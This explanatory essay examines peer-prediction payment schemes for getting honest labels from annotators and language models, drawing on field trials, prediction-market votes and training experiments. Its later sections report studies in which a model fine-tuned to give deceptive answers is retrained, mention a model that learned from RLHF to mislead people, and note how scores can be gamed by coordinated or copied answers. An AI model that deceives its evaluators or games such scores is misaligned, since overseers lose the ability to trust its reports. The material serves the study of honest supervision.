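R is the share of all reports, across similar tasks, that give the same answer, and α scales the payment. Someone who answers without looking at the task matches another report with probability R, so their expected payment before scaling by α is R × (1/R − 1) − (1 − R) = 0, whichever answer they give.

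The students graded each other's quizzes against the correct solutions, for bonus points toward their own course grade. Three groups rotated through three schemes: a fixed bonus, output agreement and the new scheme. In the first two quizzes, the scheme made no significant difference to accuracy. For the third, Radanovic and colleagues had each student grade 10 partial solutions instead of 4. Judged against the teaching assistants' grades, students then made errors in 6.9% of grades under the new scheme, 10.5% under output agreement and 12.0% with the fixed bonus.

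The results under the new payment differed significantly from those under each of the others, but only barely for the fixed bonus (p = 0.0497). With 46 students, and two earlier quizzes that showed no effect, this is weak evidence. The students paid for output agreement would have made far more errors if they had agreed to give everyone the same grade. They had the solution in front of them, so the correct grade was probably the easiest answer to coordinate on.

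An earlier test of a related payment on Mechanical Turk found larger effects. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014) reports that the payment corrected workers' biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%. The workers were doing a counting task, in which people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that these workers did not coordinate on a useless answer because there were so many possible answers. Yes-or-no labels lack that protection because they allow only two answers.

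Timko, Niederstadt and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 691 people on the German platform Clickworker (*Incentive Mechanism Design for Responsible Data Governance*, 2023). Participants went for a walk or a light run and reported seven measurements from a phone app, including distance, pace and energy burned. One group had a fixed chance of winning €50. Another had a better chance if their figures were more common among people with similar results than among participants in general. A third had to submit screenshots, which gave the researchers reliable figures for comparison.

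Some reports were absurd, including one of 283,500 calories burned in a short walk. With these included, the peer-based payment made no difference to quality. The researchers then removed the extreme values, which meant dropping about a fifth of the people in each of the two groups without screenshots. The remaining reports deviated from the reliable figures by 0.12 standard deviations under the peer-based payment and 0.19 under the fixed one, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Timko and colleagues conclude that quality did not differ, and estimate that a conclusive test would need about 1,800 people per group. Lehmann nevertheless lists the trial among those that found a significant improvement.

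The best field evidence comes from India, where people had a strong reason to lie. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked owners of very small businesses to rank others in their community by how much each would earn from extra capital, then gave out cash grants to test the rankings. The average owner earned 9.4% per month on the extra capital, while those their community ranked in the top third earned an estimated 24% to 30%.

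Duarte, in a summary published by the Harvard Kennedy School, says that people reported 27% to 35% less accurately when they knew their answers would affect who got a grant, as they favored themselves, their friends and their families. Small payments for accurate reports made people significantly more truthful, especially when they reported in private. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the study's main findings and found only a minor coding error.

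Roth and Rigol examined the theory more directly in *Paying for the Truth* (2016), an earlier working paper from the same project. They studied Witkowski and Parkes's version of the Bayesian truth serum and concluded that respondents maximized their expected pay, given their own beliefs, by answering truthfully. Players in the candy game, by contrast, could see that lying paid.

Small payments were therefore enough to offset favoritism, which gives some hope that they could also discourage annotators from misreporting to steer a model. But the neighbors were predicting profits, which the researchers could later measure, and they had watched each other's businesses for years. Neighbors who both know that someone is a good tailor can coordinate on that knowledge, while annotators who disagree about blasphemy have much less to coordinate on besides the majority view.

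### Votes that settle bets

Some online prediction markets pay people for agreeing with the majority, with large sums at stake. A market on a real event needs someone to declare what happened, and markets that run on a blockchain often leave this to a vote among the holders of a digital token. The white paper *Augur* (2015) describes a system in which token holders stake tokens on the outcome they say occurred, and those who side with the eventual consensus receive the tokens the others staked. Kleros, an online arbitration service, pays its jurors on the same principle. UMA, which handles disputes for the large prediction market Polymarket, also takes tokens from voters in the minority and gives them to the majority.

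This is output agreement among many people, and a voter who cares only about tokens should vote for whichever answer they expect to win. For most questions, the truth is the obvious answer to coordinate on. If a market is about who won a football match, every voter can look up the result and expects the others to do the same.

*Augur* adds a further safeguard. Anyone can challenge a declared outcome by raising a large enough stake against it, and each successful challenge requires more tokens than the last. If a challenge reaches 2.5% of all tokens, the system splits into one version for each possible outcome, and holders must choose which version to move their tokens to. *Augur* argues that traders will abandon any version that got the facts wrong, making its tokens worthless. This gives holders a reason beyond the vote itself to choose the true outcome, but only to the extent that traders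 can tell which outcome is true. Voters can declare a market invalid if its wording is ambiguous or subjective, in which case its creator loses a deposit.

Polymarket questions can end in dispute when their wording is unclear. In 2025, people bet well over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. UMA's voters settled the market as "no". Whether the outfit was a suit is a matter of judgment, like whether a reply is rude. A voter who sincerely thought it was a suit but expected "no" to win would have lost tokens by saying so, so we can't infer from the result how many voters thought it was one.

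Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. Although the question was factual, UMA's vote settled it as "yes" in March, and the two countries did not sign a deal until the end of April. Critics blamed one large holder who they said controlled about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. When votes are weighted by tokens, the expected vote of a known large holder can become the focal answer, because smaller voters who expect that holder to win do best by voting the same way.

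### When annotators ask the same chatbot

Annotators who paste each reply into a chatbot and copy its verdict also share a cue, and it changes from reply to reply. As with a reply's length, they can use this cue to get paid without giving their own judgment, even when the payment depends on comparing agreement across tasks.

Suppose a chatbot labels 80% of curt replies and 20% of plain replies rude. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, two honest annotators in the rude-reply example earn an average of 0.061 each per reply. If one copies the chatbot while the other stays honest, both earn 0.105, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Copying pays more because the chatbot tells curt replies from plain ones better than a single person's reaction does, and so better predicts a colleague's reaction. If both copy, each earns 0.50, and the company collects only the chatbot's labels.

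Zhang, Pang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on language models and crowdsourced data, propose a way to detect workers who submit a language model's answers as their own, without knowing the right answers. The usual tools for spotting machine-written text don't work on yes-or-no answers because they need text to examine. Under the proposed method, the company collecting the answers has a language model label at least some of the items, then measures how far two workers' answers agree beyond what those labels would explain.

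We can apply this idea to Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment by comparing each reply only with other replies that the chatbot labeled the same way. Within such a group, someone who copies the chatbot's label gives the same answer every time, just like someone who always says yes or always says no.

| Annotators | Average pay, any other reply as comparison | Average pay, only replies with the same chatbot label |
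| --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| One honest, one copying | 0.105 | 0 |
| Both copying | 0.50 | 0 |

Honest annotators also lose about a third of their pay, because the company no longer rewards agreement that the chatbot could have supplied. If the chatbot could tell curt replies from plain ones perfectly, they would earn nothing, because their reactions to replies of the same kind are unrelated. The method works only if people share something that the chatbot misses. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that it reliably detected low-effort cheating in existing crowdsourced data. But the company has to use a model whose labels resemble those of the chatbot that its annotators consult. If annotators only occasionally add their own opinion, there may also be too little left to measure.

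### How many honest people does a payment need?

Whether people report sincerely seems to depend mostly on which answer they can most easily agree on. In the candy game, that was a constant answer, which paid more than honesty under the first two rules. In the Swiss course, it was the official solution, and in the Indian communities, it was probably what neighbors had seen of each other's businesses. People also report more sincerely if they don't see each other's reports, have many possible answers to choose from, and can't earn anything by always giving the same answer.

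The number of people who are honest from the start matters as well. Radanovic and colleagues calculate how large the stakes must be if at least a share β of workers will do the task and report honestly, while everyone else answers without looking. Doing the task becomes the best choice for everyone if

α > cost of effort / (β × average gain in the chance of a match)

In the rude-reply example, with effort worth 10 cents, α must be at least $1.63 if everyone else is honest, the same stakes as in peer betting. If only a fifth of annotators are expected to be honest, α must be more than $8. A match on "rude" then pays about $28, and every mismatch costs $8. In practice the gain from effort may often be this small. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (Shnayder and Parkes, 2016) simulated several payment rules on three million grades from online courses and found that effort added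 relatively little to a student's score under any of them, because graders disagreed so often.

The formula assumes that people who skip the work give answers unrelated to the item. It doesn't deter annotators from copying a chatbot's labels, because copying pays more than honesty even when every other annotator is honest. The company can remove that advantage only for cues it knows about and can reproduce, such as a chatbot's label or the length of a reply, and not for a stereotype that annotators share and the company has never noticed.

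## Do the assumptions hold for values that people dispute or have not formed?

All these payments use one person's report as evidence about another's. In the rude-reply example, the reports are linked because a curt reply makes everyone more likely to say yes. This works even if curt replies aren't truly rude, as long as they bother more people than plain ones do, so a company can use most of these payments without believing in moral facts. But something must influence different people's answers in the same direction, and annotators must know what they are judging.

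### What annotators report on

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. In the first, which he calls extension, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described their work this way, as aligning a model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". In the second, they give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, they settle a question because they represent the public, like a small legislature.

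| Role | Example from Coyne | What the reports have in common | Sincere report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | What the designers would say | A best guess at the designers' view |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | The fact | What the annotator believes |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | How the community reacts | The annotator's own reaction, or a forecast of other people's |
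| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Nothing that the annotators are trying to estimate | A vote |

The company can use gold labels for extension and doesn't need peer-based payments. The theory fits facts well, although the company will also pay annotators who report a misconception they share. It also fits community reactions, as long as the company makes clear which of the two possible reports it wants.

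The assumptions fit worst when annotators act as an authority. Votes on different questions may still be correlated, so the company could calculate payments. But paying annotators more when their votes help predict other people's gives them a reason for their vote that has nothing to do with the question. Annotators in this role also have the strongest reason to exaggerate their views to steer the model. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is the wrong test of quality here, because they are setting a standard and may reasonably disagree about it.

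Companies often leave the annotator's role unclear. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labelers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a labeler could not tell whether to judge by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Under peer-based payments, honest people can lose money because of such confusion. Suppose half of the annotators in the rude-reply example think "Is this rude?" means "Would most people find this rude?" Since only 40% of people find even curt replies rude, these annotators sincerely answer no every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which compares agreement across tasks, then gives them nothing, the same as if they had not read the replies. The other half earn an average of 0.031 instead of 0.061, because half of their colleagues now give the same answer for curt and plain replies.

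### Views that form when someone asks

People may answer a question without holding a judgment they could sincerely report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace this problem to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often almost unrelated. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a good and a bad answer reflect real preferences, but they worry more about questions of harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

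They looked for such answers in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by finding very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and the model's response were identical both times. One annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

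Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these 44 cases to annotators having no real view and 14 to annotators constructing a view on the spot. In one of the 14, an annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

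These inconsistencies don't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model. If some of them have permissive views that they apply unevenly, removing them would also remove those views from the data.

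Peer-based payments that compare agreement across tasks give nothing, on average, to people who have no view and answer at random. But they can reward people with no view if the wording of a question creates their answers, because everyone who sees the same wording is pushed in the same direction. Suppose nobody has a settled view about a set of prompts, half of which happen to use alarming words. If people call 70% of the alarming prompts harmful and 30% of the others, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment gives them an average of 0.08. That is more than the 0.061 that honest annotators in the rude-reply example earn for reactions they really have.

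The company could show each annotator a randomly chosen wording of each prompt. The wording would then no longer affect all annotators in the same way, and the average payment in this example would fall to zero. The company would need several wordings that mean the same thing, which are difficult to write when the wording is part of what people are judging.

### Choices that people do not recognize

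*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly annotators hold a preference once they have stated it. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked them to justify it, but on four of the 20 trials it secretly showed the rejected response instead. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet.

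The result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants chose before the swap, and the justification page showed only one response, without a label. They may have forgotten the wording, or noticed something odd and not bothered to object. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the justification matched the response they had originally chosen, so part of the first judgment had survived. In 21% it matched the swapped response, and in most of the rest it was too vague to tell. Testing whether people would make the same choices again would require asking them twice, which Wu leaves to future work.

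Wu also measured how much unreliable choices matter by training small reward models on comparisons with some labels reversed. In a model with 86 million parameters, reversing about 16% of labels at random halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The same would happen if about a third of choices were coin flips, since a coin flip gives the wrong label half the time. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it took twice as many reversals to halve the gap. But when Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons, where people are probably least sure of their views, both models lost nearly all of the signal.

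A payment might help people form a view by giving them a reason to think harder, but it could also influence which view they form. Annotators who know that their pay depends on colleagues' answers will consider those colleagues while forming their own opinions. They may then sincerely adopt the opinion they expect others to hold. The company could not detect this, because the annotators would not be lying.

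### When an honest minority loses money

Other people have firm views and disagree. Suppose a company asks annotators whether a frank or a gentle answer to a seriously ill patient is better, and shows the two answers in random order. Of the annotators, 70% value frankness and choose the frank answer 80% of the time. The other 30% value gentleness and choose the gentle answer 80% of the time. Overall, 62% of sincere choices favor the frank answer.

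The table shows what a member of the 30% group can expect under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment if everyone else is sincere.

| What the annotator does | Chance of matching a random colleague | Average pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses sincerely | 42.8% | −0.072 |
| Always picks the first answer without reading | 50% | 0 |
| Chooses the opposite of what they think | 57.2% | +0.072 |
| Always picks the frank answer | 62% | +0.12 |

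At $1 per point, this annotator loses $72 over 1,000 comparisons by being honest, while an honest member of the majority gains $72. The annotator would do better not to read the answers, and better still to pretend to value frankness. If the whole minority always picks the frank answer, the frank share rises from 62% to 86%, and the gap between the two answers' scores in the reward model rises from 0.5 to 1.8. The company would conclude that people strongly prefer frankness, although nobody's values had changed. (Members of the majority would also gain by hiding their occasional preference for a gentle answer.)

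Changing the payment formula cannot solve this by itself. *Peer Truth Serum* proves that no payment can make honesty strictly the best choice regardless of people's priors. In the frank-or-gentle example, someone who prefers the frank answer and someone who prefers the gentle one both expect 62% of colleagues to choose the frank one. If pay depends only on their own report and their colleagues' reports, both can expect the same pay for any given report. The report with the highest expected pay is therefore the same for both, but it can be honest for only one of them.

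The Bayesian truth serum has the same difficulty. If everyone knows the 62% figure, everyone forecasts it, and both answers score zero because neither is more common than forecast. The minority then neither gains nor loses by answering honestly. If the groups have different priors, honesty can lower the minority's scores, as it did for the annotator in the earlier example who thought her colleagues were thick-skinned.

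*Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) removes the need for a common prior by asking each person for one report before they see the item and another afterwards. The company infers a person's opinion from whether their forecast of a colleague's answer rises or falls between the two reports. People can start from different beliefs, but the method still assumes that liking an answer makes a person expect others to like it more. Before reading, an annotator in the gentle minority puts the chance that a colleague will choose the first answer at 50%. If the first answer is the gentle one, the annotator's forecast falls to 38%, and the company wrongly infers that the annotator prefers the other answer.

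### Paying groups for disagreeing

To tell the two annotators in the example apart, the company needs other information about them, such as how they answered other questions. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, use such information to extend Correlated Agreement, which pays for any positively correlated pair of answers. They calculate which pairs are correlated separately for each combination of groups. In the example, two members of the same group earn money when they agree. A member of the majority and a member of the minority earn money when they disagree, because their honest answers tend to differ. Every honest annotator now earns an average of 0.18, whichever group they or their colleague belong to.

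The company can infer the groups from the answers, putting two annotators in the same group if their answers relate similarly to a third person's. Grouping also reduces the data needed, because 1,000 annotators form 499,500 pairs, while ten groups form only 55, counting each group paired with itself. But it makes the guarantee approximate, since an annotator may gain a little by lying. The limit on that gain depends on how much people differ within their group and how accurately the company has estimated the correlations.

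Agarwal and colleagues estimated the first of these errors on eight crowdsourcing datasets, whose tasks included telling ducks from other waterbirds, identifying dog breeds, and rating how appropriate websites were. When the number of groups was 15% of the number of workers, an average worker could gain less than 20% of their expected pay by lying. That meant using many groups, about 40 for the 269 people who rated websites. The researchers also assumed that the company had enough data to estimate the correlations accurately. They used the known right answers to work out how each worker tended to answer, but with disputed values, a company would have to find the groups without an answer key.

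The payments also cannot distinguish people who hold opposite values from people who report the opposite of what they think, and more data would not solve this. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of "contrarian" students who flip good and bad grades when they mark each other's essays. Once the company has learned their habit, it pays them for a bad grade where an accurate student gives a good one. Contrarians therefore earn the same as people who sincerely hold opposite values, and a reward model trained on either group's choices learns the same thing.

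It also cannot tell a disagreement about values from a disagreement about words. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may be consistent. The company should rewrite the question if two groups read a word differently, but record the difference if they want different things.

Agarwal and colleagues also assume that people base their reports only on their own reaction. If annotators can see which answer is gentle, members of the minority earn 0.30 by always choosing it, but only 0.18 by choosing sincerely. They no longer have to imitate the majority, but they earn more by imitating a typical member of their own group than by reporting their own reactions.

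### Tastes that reveal nothing about other people

*Collective Revelation* uses a question about a purely personal preference, "Do you prefer red or white wine?", to describe what the Bayesian truth serum must assume. The method must assume that chance determines each person's taste independently, like a coin toss, and that everyone knows how the results of such tosses are distributed.

The less people know about that distribution, the more their own taste should change their forecast. If they think every possible share of red-wine drinkers is equally likely, someone who prefers red should expect two thirds of people to agree. If they have already seen 100 answers, evenly split, their own taste only raises the forecast from 50% to 50.5%. If they know the exact share, their taste doesn't change the forecast at all, which violates Miller and colleagues' condition of stochastic relevance. In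 their model, this condition fails only by coincidence, but for a familiar taste it fails because people already know how common the taste is.

Payments become impractical well before the link disappears. In peer betting, where people bet on the share of yes answers, an annotator whose forecast moves from 50% to 50.5% expects to gain half a percent of the stakes by answering honestly. Covering 10 cents' worth of effort would take stakes of about $20 per question, compared with $1.63 in the rude-reply example.

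Goel and Faltings, in *Personalized Peer Truth Serum for Eliciting Multi-Attribute Personal Data*, offer a way to restore the link. They wanted people to report measurements that nobody else could check, such as their height and the size of their wrists. One person's wrist says little about a stranger's, but it says something about the wrists of people with similar bodies. The company therefore uses a person's other answers to find a group of similar people and pays

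score = log(how common the answer is in the group / how common it is overall)

Suppose the company asks annotators whether they generally prefer frank or gentle answers, and their answers to other questions reveal the same 70% and 30% groups as before. In the smaller group, 80% prefer gentle answers, compared with 38% of all annotators. A member of that group earns log(0.80/0.38) = 0.74 for "gentle" and log(0.20/0.62) = −1.13 for "frank". Most of the minority can now answer honestly without losing money. But members who prefer frank answers and know what their group usually prefers now gain by lying. Goel and Faltings's proof avoids this by assuming people are unsure what is typical of their group, so that their own answer is evidence about it.

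The method also needs each person's answers to different questions to be related. Goel and Faltings prove that an honest person's average score equals the mutual information between their answer and their group. They estimated this at 0.42 for the body measurements of 507 people, but only 0.02 for US census data that included age, working hours and education. Only about 32% of the people in the census data would have earned a positive score by answering truthfully. Someone's other opinions may predict their view of abortion well and their view of flattery badly, so a company would need some trusted answers to test each question before using the method. It would also have to ask its annotators about opinions unrelated to the job.

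### How little the serum needs

Defenders of the Bayesian truth serum can reply that it requires only that people's own views shift their estimates of other people's views, not that people agree or that a shared truth exists. Psychologists have observed this tendency since the false consensus experiments of the 1970s.

The estimates don't have to be accurate. Suppose people who prefer the gentle answer forecast that 50% will choose it, and people who prefer the frank one forecast that 30% will. The true share is 38%, so both are wrong. If those who prefer the gentle answer know the other side's forecast, they expect the geometric mean of the forecasts to be about 39%, which gives them an expected score of log(0.50/0.39) = 0.26 for answering honestly and −0.17 for lying. Those who prefer the frank answer expect 0.10 for honesty and −0.15 for lying. Both groups, including the minority who prefer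 the gentle answer, expect to score higher by being honest.

This is a good reply to the objection that values have no right answer. But the example works only if respondents also believe that people who disagree with them make a different forecast. If people who prefer the gentle answer assume that everyone forecasts 50%, they expect a score of zero whatever they say.

The shift may also be small for the most familiar disputes. In the experiment by Jakobsen and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans made nearly the same estimates of the average rating, even though their own ratings differed. People who have argued about abortion for years know roughly how many disagree with them. People's own views should affect their estimates more on an unfamiliar question, such as how a chatbot should talk to someone who believes it is conscious. But people are also least likely to have a settled view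 on such questions.

### What honest answers leave undecided

Even if every annotator reported sincerely, the company would still have to combine their answers. In the frank-or-gentle example, the frank answer gets 62% of the choices and a slightly higher score when annotators report honestly. A model trained to get the highest score would give nearly every patient the frank answer, including those who share the minority's values.

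Whether this is a mistake depends on the annotators' role. If they are extending the designers' judgment, Coyne thinks the company can usually treat disagreement as noise and go with the majority. If they are giving evidence about a community, the company should keep the percentages, because it wanted to learn how opinion is split. If they have authority, choosing between majority rule and some protection for minorities is itself a moral question. He recommends separate procedures for collecting and combining judgments of different qualities, such as style, accuracy and offensiveness.

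A fair combination of honest answers can still be wrong. Suppose all the annotators sincerely see nothing wrong with a set of replies that demean a group to which none of them belongs. Any reasonable voting rule would approve the replies. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment would give the annotators nothing, but only because their answers look the same as those of annotators who always report no problem without reading. Coyne points out that often only people in a particular situation can anticipate how something will harm them. To learn about that harm, the company would have to hire some of those people, because its current annotators can't report what they don't know, however much it pays them to be honest.

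## What happens when language models give the reports and the scores train them?

Researchers have begun to apply peer-based scores to reports from language models instead of annotators, and to train the models on those scores. A model needs no extra pay to read a reply closely, and it can answer thousands of questions, so random variation in the scores averages out. It also doesn't have to understand the scoring rule, because training shifts it toward answers that score well until no small change raises the score. Training can therefore stop at an equilibrium whether or not the answers there are honest.

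### A weak model that scores stronger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give models three roles. The source and the target answer the same question separately. The expert, which can be far weaker than either, estimates how likely the target's answer is, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source earns

score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

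If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 20%, the source scores log 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, the source scores −0.69. Every participant serves as the source for every other. On average this rewards mutual information, so models that always give the same answer score zero, because the expert would predict that answer anyway.

The answers are written arguments, typically 300 to 1,000 words long. To get the probabilities, the researchers show the expert three earlier questions with answers from two students, "Alice" and "Bob", followed by the new question and Alice's answer. They then calculate the probability that the expert would write Bob's answer word for word. For comparison, they repeat this without Alice's answers.

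Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score on average. As with the mutual information payment described earlier, this is because altering an answer can't make it more informative. Other equilibria can still tie with honesty, for instance one where everyone swaps the labels.

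The second theorem drops the common prior. Each participant and expert instead has a prior drawn at random from the same population of priors. With probability 1 − δ, honesty is then an equilibrium up to a possible gain of ε from lying, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

16(I + L)/ε × log[(I + L)/ε + |A|/δ]

I limits how strongly one participant's answer can be linked to another's, and L limits how far two priors can differ, both on a logarithmic scale. |A| is the number of possible answers. A large and varied pool helps because a lie designed to fool one particular expert has little effect on the average.

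For a yes-or-no question with I and L both equal to log 2, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, the formula requires about 880 participants and as many experts. Even that ε is large compared with the 0.014 that honest annotators in the rude-reply example would average under this score. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem guarantees little about it.

### Retraining a model that had learned to deceive

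For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they had four copies of Llama answer questions and instructed one to deceive. SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, served as the expert. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

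This restored most of the lost accuracy. The baseline was to train on grades from 1 to 10, given by a model that read each answer. It worked less well, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert.

Another test compared the two kinds of score with the correctness of individual answers from models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlations.

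| Parameters of the expert or grader | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Even a good score tends to correlate only weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome, but the opposite trends are striking. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. If the juror can work out the case alone, a witness adds little, so honest and dishonest testimony earn similar scores. But when the juror has to rely on the witness, a lie makes the prediction noticeably worse.

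The same pattern appeared with deception. Direct grading did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the grader's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. When the expert had 0.36 billion parameters, the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model outscored its deceptive version on 80% of questions. When the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral scored copies of itself, the figure was 53%. The trend also held for a model that had learned from ordinary RLHF to mislead people, without instructions to lie.

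In tests on honest models, the researchers scored three versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using Mistral as the expert. The larger versions tended to score higher.

A company would still have to choose the expert, and in the table the score favored wrong answers at 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a few tasks with known answers. The method would then still depend on gold labels, which don't exist for disputed values.

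The method also depends on how many of the other participants are honest. In a test with four participants and Mistral as the expert, the honest ones scored higher when one of the four lied, but the liars scored higher when two or three did. With a smaller expert, a participant gained overall by switching from lying to honesty even when the other three lied. The retraining experiment had an honest majority and a fixed set of pairs, so it didn't test what happens when a whole population of models trains against the score for a long time.

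### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Kong's determinant rule. One model, the generator, answers a question, and three other models, the discriminators, each label the answer correct or incorrect. Kong's rule scores each discriminator by comparing its labels with those of each other discriminator. The generator earns a reward when its answer matches the discriminators' majority verdict.

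The method adjusts only the probabilities with which each model chooses its answers or labels. Over ten rounds, it moves them toward whatever raises the score. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, which stay fixed. The table gives accuracy on four sets of exam questions.

| Test | Best rival method | Best single discriminator beforehand | Majority vote after the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
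| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The game beats the rival methods, including one that rewards a generator and a discriminator for agreeing with each other, by 9 points on ARC-Challenge and nearly 11 on MMLU. Part of that gain comes from weak models catching up with a strong one. On ARC-Challenge, one discriminator went from 57% to 86%, while the one that started strongest improved only from 83% to 85%. On GPQA, the score of 22.5% is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

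The determinant rule gives equally high scores if all the discriminators reverse their labels. Chen, Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the models start close to honest and stay that way. They also assume that once the right answer is known, one model's judgment doesn't help predict another's, on the grounds that the models process each question separately. But models that work separately may still have learned the same mistakes.

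### Shared mistakes

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. When several models got a question wrong on a mathematics test, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35, even though the strings gave no basis for choosing. Shared factual knowledge can't explain this, so the researchers attribute it to similarities in how the models learn.

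This is a serious problem for payments based on agreement across tasks. If each letter is equally common, a correlation of 0.35 means that two models match on 51% of strings instead of the 25% expected by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment would give them 0.26 per string, though there is nothing to judge, while honest annotators in the rude-reply example earn 0.061.

The Bayesian truth serum is no better at picking answers. Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four models judge 871 code-review items and predict one another's answers. Every variant of the serum, including the surprisingly popular rule, was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, a statistically significant difference. Another 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern. However, the variants estimated confidence better, with calibration errors 21% to 32%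 lower than the majority vote's.

Liu blames shared training data. The surprisingly popular rule relies on an informed minority, as in the Philadelphia example. A group of models trained on largely the same text rarely contains such a minority, so their forecasts add little information to their votes. Liu adds that models aren't strategic and that their stated confidence isn't a coherent belief. The experiment used the serum only to combine answers and didn't train any model to earn a high score, so it provides little evidence about how the serum works as an incentive.

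Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found a larger failure on a small set of expert-level yes-or-no questions, where the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On their other tests, the opposite answer did no better than chance, so a company couldn't fix the rule by reversing it. The models were also better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what was true.

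### Labels that predict each other

Internal Coherence Maximization applies the idea of mutual prediction within a single model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but has had no training as an assistant. They search for a set of labels that maximizes

α × Σ log P(label, given its item and all the other labeled items) − number of contradictions

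The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The weight α balances predictability against contradictions, such as calling A better than B and also B better than A.

Suppose the items are four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the test. If the labels are false, true, false and true, a model that sees three of the labels can easily guess the fourth, because together they fit what it has learned about the word "harmless".

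Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an item, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. The search keeps the change if the total rises. It also occasionally keeps a change that lowers the total, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape a bad start.

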